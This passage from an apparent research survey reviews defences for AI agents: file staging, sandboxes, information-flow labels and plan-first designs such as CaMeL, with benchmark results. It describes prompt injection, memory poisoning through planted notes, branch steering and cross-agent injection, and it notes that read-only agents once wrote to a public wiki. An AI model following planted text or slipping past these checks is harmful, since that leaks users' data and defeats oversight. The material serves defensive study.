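YoloFS is a system for Linux that puts the new version of any file an agent changes in a separate area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and can keep working with it, but can't commit it to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them.

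YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of what changed. If a command deleted something unexpected, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try another way. Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a program tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user. The user can answer once or set a rule for that path.

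The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they looked like part of the job. For instance, one setup script had replaced the project's settings with others that seemed suitable. The original files were still safe, but they would stay safe only if the user spotted the problem during the review.

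The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice in the summary. A harmful change would be harder to notice among thousands of legitimate ones. In a separate speed test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files at the end of one job, more than anyone would check individually.

Another test used 112 simple file operations to see whether the protection got in the way:

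| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of permission decisions for Claude Code without making it less successful. Codex needed just as few, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command has to leave it. Codex shows the user the command, which may be long and hard to interpret, while YoloFS shows the file a program is trying to open. Software answered the requests in both tests, so neither shows whether people make better decisions with YoloFS.

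### What sandboxes, restricted access and backups leave open

An agent can still damage anything inside its sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, hostile text could lead the agent to send out sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work, which tempts people to turn them off. Zhong and colleagues compared the safeguards of six coding agents. Only Codex and Cursor used a sandbox by default, and both offered to rerun a failed command outside it.

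The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access its job requires. An agent that checks invoices could have a login that lets it read the ledger but not change it, while a separate agent makes payments. This works well for a job with known steps, but it is harder when the agent has to find out as it goes which files it needs.

In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured how much tight limits can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks, an agent built on GPT-6.2 Sol completed 78% of its attempts without restrictions. In a strict sandbox, where it could read files but not change them and could reach only software repositories, it completed 2%. This is an extreme case, because most terminal tasks require changing files. In a standard sandbox, based on settings from Claude Code, it completed 64%.

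Backups can reverse deletions, but only of the files they cover. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include large data files and files containing passwords. An agent can also delete the folder that holds git's history. A snapshot of the whole disk covers more, but restoring it erases any work people have saved since it was taken. Keeping the agent's changes in a separate copy until they are accepted avoids this problem, because they can be discarded without affecting anyone else's work.

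### Actions that no snapshot can undo

Restoring files doesn't reverse what an agent has done outside its folder. A company can replace a leaked password, and a supplier may return a mistaken payment, though that takes a new transaction and the supplier's cooperation. Some actions, such as leaking a customer list, can't be reversed at all.

Protection for these actions has to work before they happen. Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH, a shell that checks what agents' commands do, therefore checks each network request before letting it out, while it stages file changes until the command ends, as YoloFS does. It checks even requests that only read a web page, because the address itself can carry information to the server. Kim and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI agents allowed only to read the web managed to write to a public wiki.

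Discarding staged changes can erase the record of a payment, just as returning to an earlier version in git can. Suppose a command pays an invoice, records the payment in a file, and then makes another file change that the accountant rejects. FLOWSH discards all of a command's file changes together, so the payment record would disappear too. Developers should keep records of outside actions where undoing file changes can't erase them, such as in the software that sends the payments.

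A check in a stub or outside the sandbox can hold a payment until a person approves it. Delay also helps. If the agent only adds payments to a queue, and other software sends them in the evening, the accountant has a few hours in which a wrong payment is easy to remove.

### When hostile text becomes a note

An agent that keeps notes can be misled long after it has read something harmful. Suppose a document from outside the company contains a sentence written to look like one of the accountant's preferences. The agent mistakes the sentence for a real preference and saves it in its notes. The document soon leaves the context. The next month, the agent loads the note in a new session, with no sign that it came from outside the company, and follows it.

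Security researchers call this general technique prompt injection, or memory poisoning when it works through saved notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested memory poisoning on five memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and Graphiti. In each test, an agent did a series of separate tasks, such as handling email, banking or travel. A tool result in one task contained a hostile instruction, and the researchers checked whether it affected later tasks. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. None was a plain folder of Markdown notes, but such a folder has the same basic weakness if the agent saves what it reads.

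A planted note can also spread. If the agent acts on it, the agent may save a new note that describes what it did and repeats the instruction. Someone who deletes the first note may leave the second in place.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long jobs when they save a lot and retrieve it readily, but that the same settings give hostile text more chances to enter memory and be retrieved later. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

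Because the files are readable, a person can find a planted note, but few people will reread hundreds of notes before every run. Even someone who does may miss it, because a false preference looks just like a true one unless the reader knows that the accountant never expressed it.

A record of each note's source makes the check much easier. A program can list every note about payments that doesn't come from a message by the company's own staff, and a person can review that short list. The harness should record the source, because a model that has mistaken a stranger's sentence for the accountant's may also name the wrong source. If a document later turns out to be hostile, the same records show which notes came from it. Like the dependency links Wang and colleagues tested, these records help only where the software has captured them.

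### Following data through the shell

FLOWSH keeps such records automatically. It uses information-flow control, which labels data and carries the labels along as programs use the data. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it.

When a command opens a file or contacts a server, FLOWSH adds the labels of that source to the command's own. The combined label is always the stricter one. If any input is untrusted, everything the command produces is untrusted. If two inputs have different permitted readers, only those on both lists may read the result:

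{accountant, auditor} ∩ {accountant, Kessler} = {accountant}

A report that combines the ledger with a Kessler invoice could therefore go only to the accountant, and FLOWSH would block the agent from sending it to Kessler. The labels stay with the files after the session ends, so a note saved from an outside document is still untrusted a month later, regardless of its contents.

Kim and colleagues tested the agent on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on attacks built from some of those tasks. The agent either had nobody to ask for approval or could ask an imaginary perfect approver, who refused every action caused by an attack and allowed everything else. The attack test was severe because the researchers let the attacker decide everything the model wrote once hostile text had reached it.

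| Protection | Tasks completed with a perfect approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed with nobody to ask | Successful attacks with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels on the conversation only | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0 of 40 |

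With a perfect approver, FLOWSH lowered task success by 8 points and removed most of the approval requests. When there was nobody to ask, it lowered task success by 35 points on the office tasks and 16 on Terminal-Bench. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also found that these checks reduce requests, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, without lowering task success.

When there was nobody to ask, almost all of the drop in completed runs came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. FLOWSH completed only 6 of the 27 runs of those tasks, compared with all 24 runs of the others. The invoice job combines both kinds of data, because suppliers write the invoices and the ledger is confidential.

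Real approvers are also far from perfect. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests add up. Fewer requests might make people more careful, but the study didn't test this.

Each file has only one label, so adding one untrusted line to a shared notes file makes the whole file untrusted, along with the output of every command that later reads it. Keeping a separate file for each source would limit this. FLOWSH also ends every background program when a command finishes, which caused 21 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Jobs took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens than without protection.

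The tested rules were designed to stop attackers. They let confidential data go anywhere as long as everything the agent had read was trusted, so they would not stop an agent from sending the ledger to the wrong address by mistake. A stricter rule would, but it would interrupt more legitimate work.

### Plans that hostile text cannot rewrite

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes the agent write its program before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

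A plan for paying a supplier might look like this:

```python
email = latest_email("Kessler")
bill = ask_reader("Find the invoice number and amount", email)
pay_invoice(bill.number, bill.amount, "EUR")
```

The email can't add a fourth line, because the planning model never sees the email. But the email can still supply a false amount. The rules have to catch that, for example by refusing any amount that comes from an email and doesn't match the ledger.

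False data can also change which steps of a plan run. If the plan has one branch for unpaid invoices and another for paid ones, an email that misstates whether an invoice has been paid can make the program take the wrong branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and show that it works against agents that operate a computer through its screen.

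Their agents had to plan without seeing what would happen. A plan for screen work had to cover so many possible situations that it contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for tasks with ordinary tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that the strongest models had without this protection. Planning this way would also limit agents on jobs like ordering the iPad, where the agent learned from each error what to try next.

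Defenses can also prevent agents that use ordinary tools from completing many harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the system the paper introduces. SecureClaw stopped most attacks, but not all.

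*SPA* (2026) measures the effect of the data checks separately from that of planning first. When its agent planned first, it completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29% with them. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. They also stopped the only four attacks, out of 949, that had succeeded without them. Planning first therefore provided nearly all the protection in this test, though four successful attacks on a bank account could matter more than many failed tasks.

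Some later work tries to make the checks less disruptive. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs, so a plan with a forbidden payment fails at once and the model can repair it, instead of failing after an hour of work. Their method can also enforce rules about the whole job, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Because the method simplifies loops to make the check possible, it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis that ran no language models, suggests giving sensitive tools to only a few agents in a group, so that the checks interfere less with the others.

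*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent in a group with CaMeL doesn't protect the group, because one agent can copy untrusted text into its request to another, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. The paper's solution is to send instructions and data separately. In its tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and none with instructions and data separated. The separation reduced task success, but by less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest.
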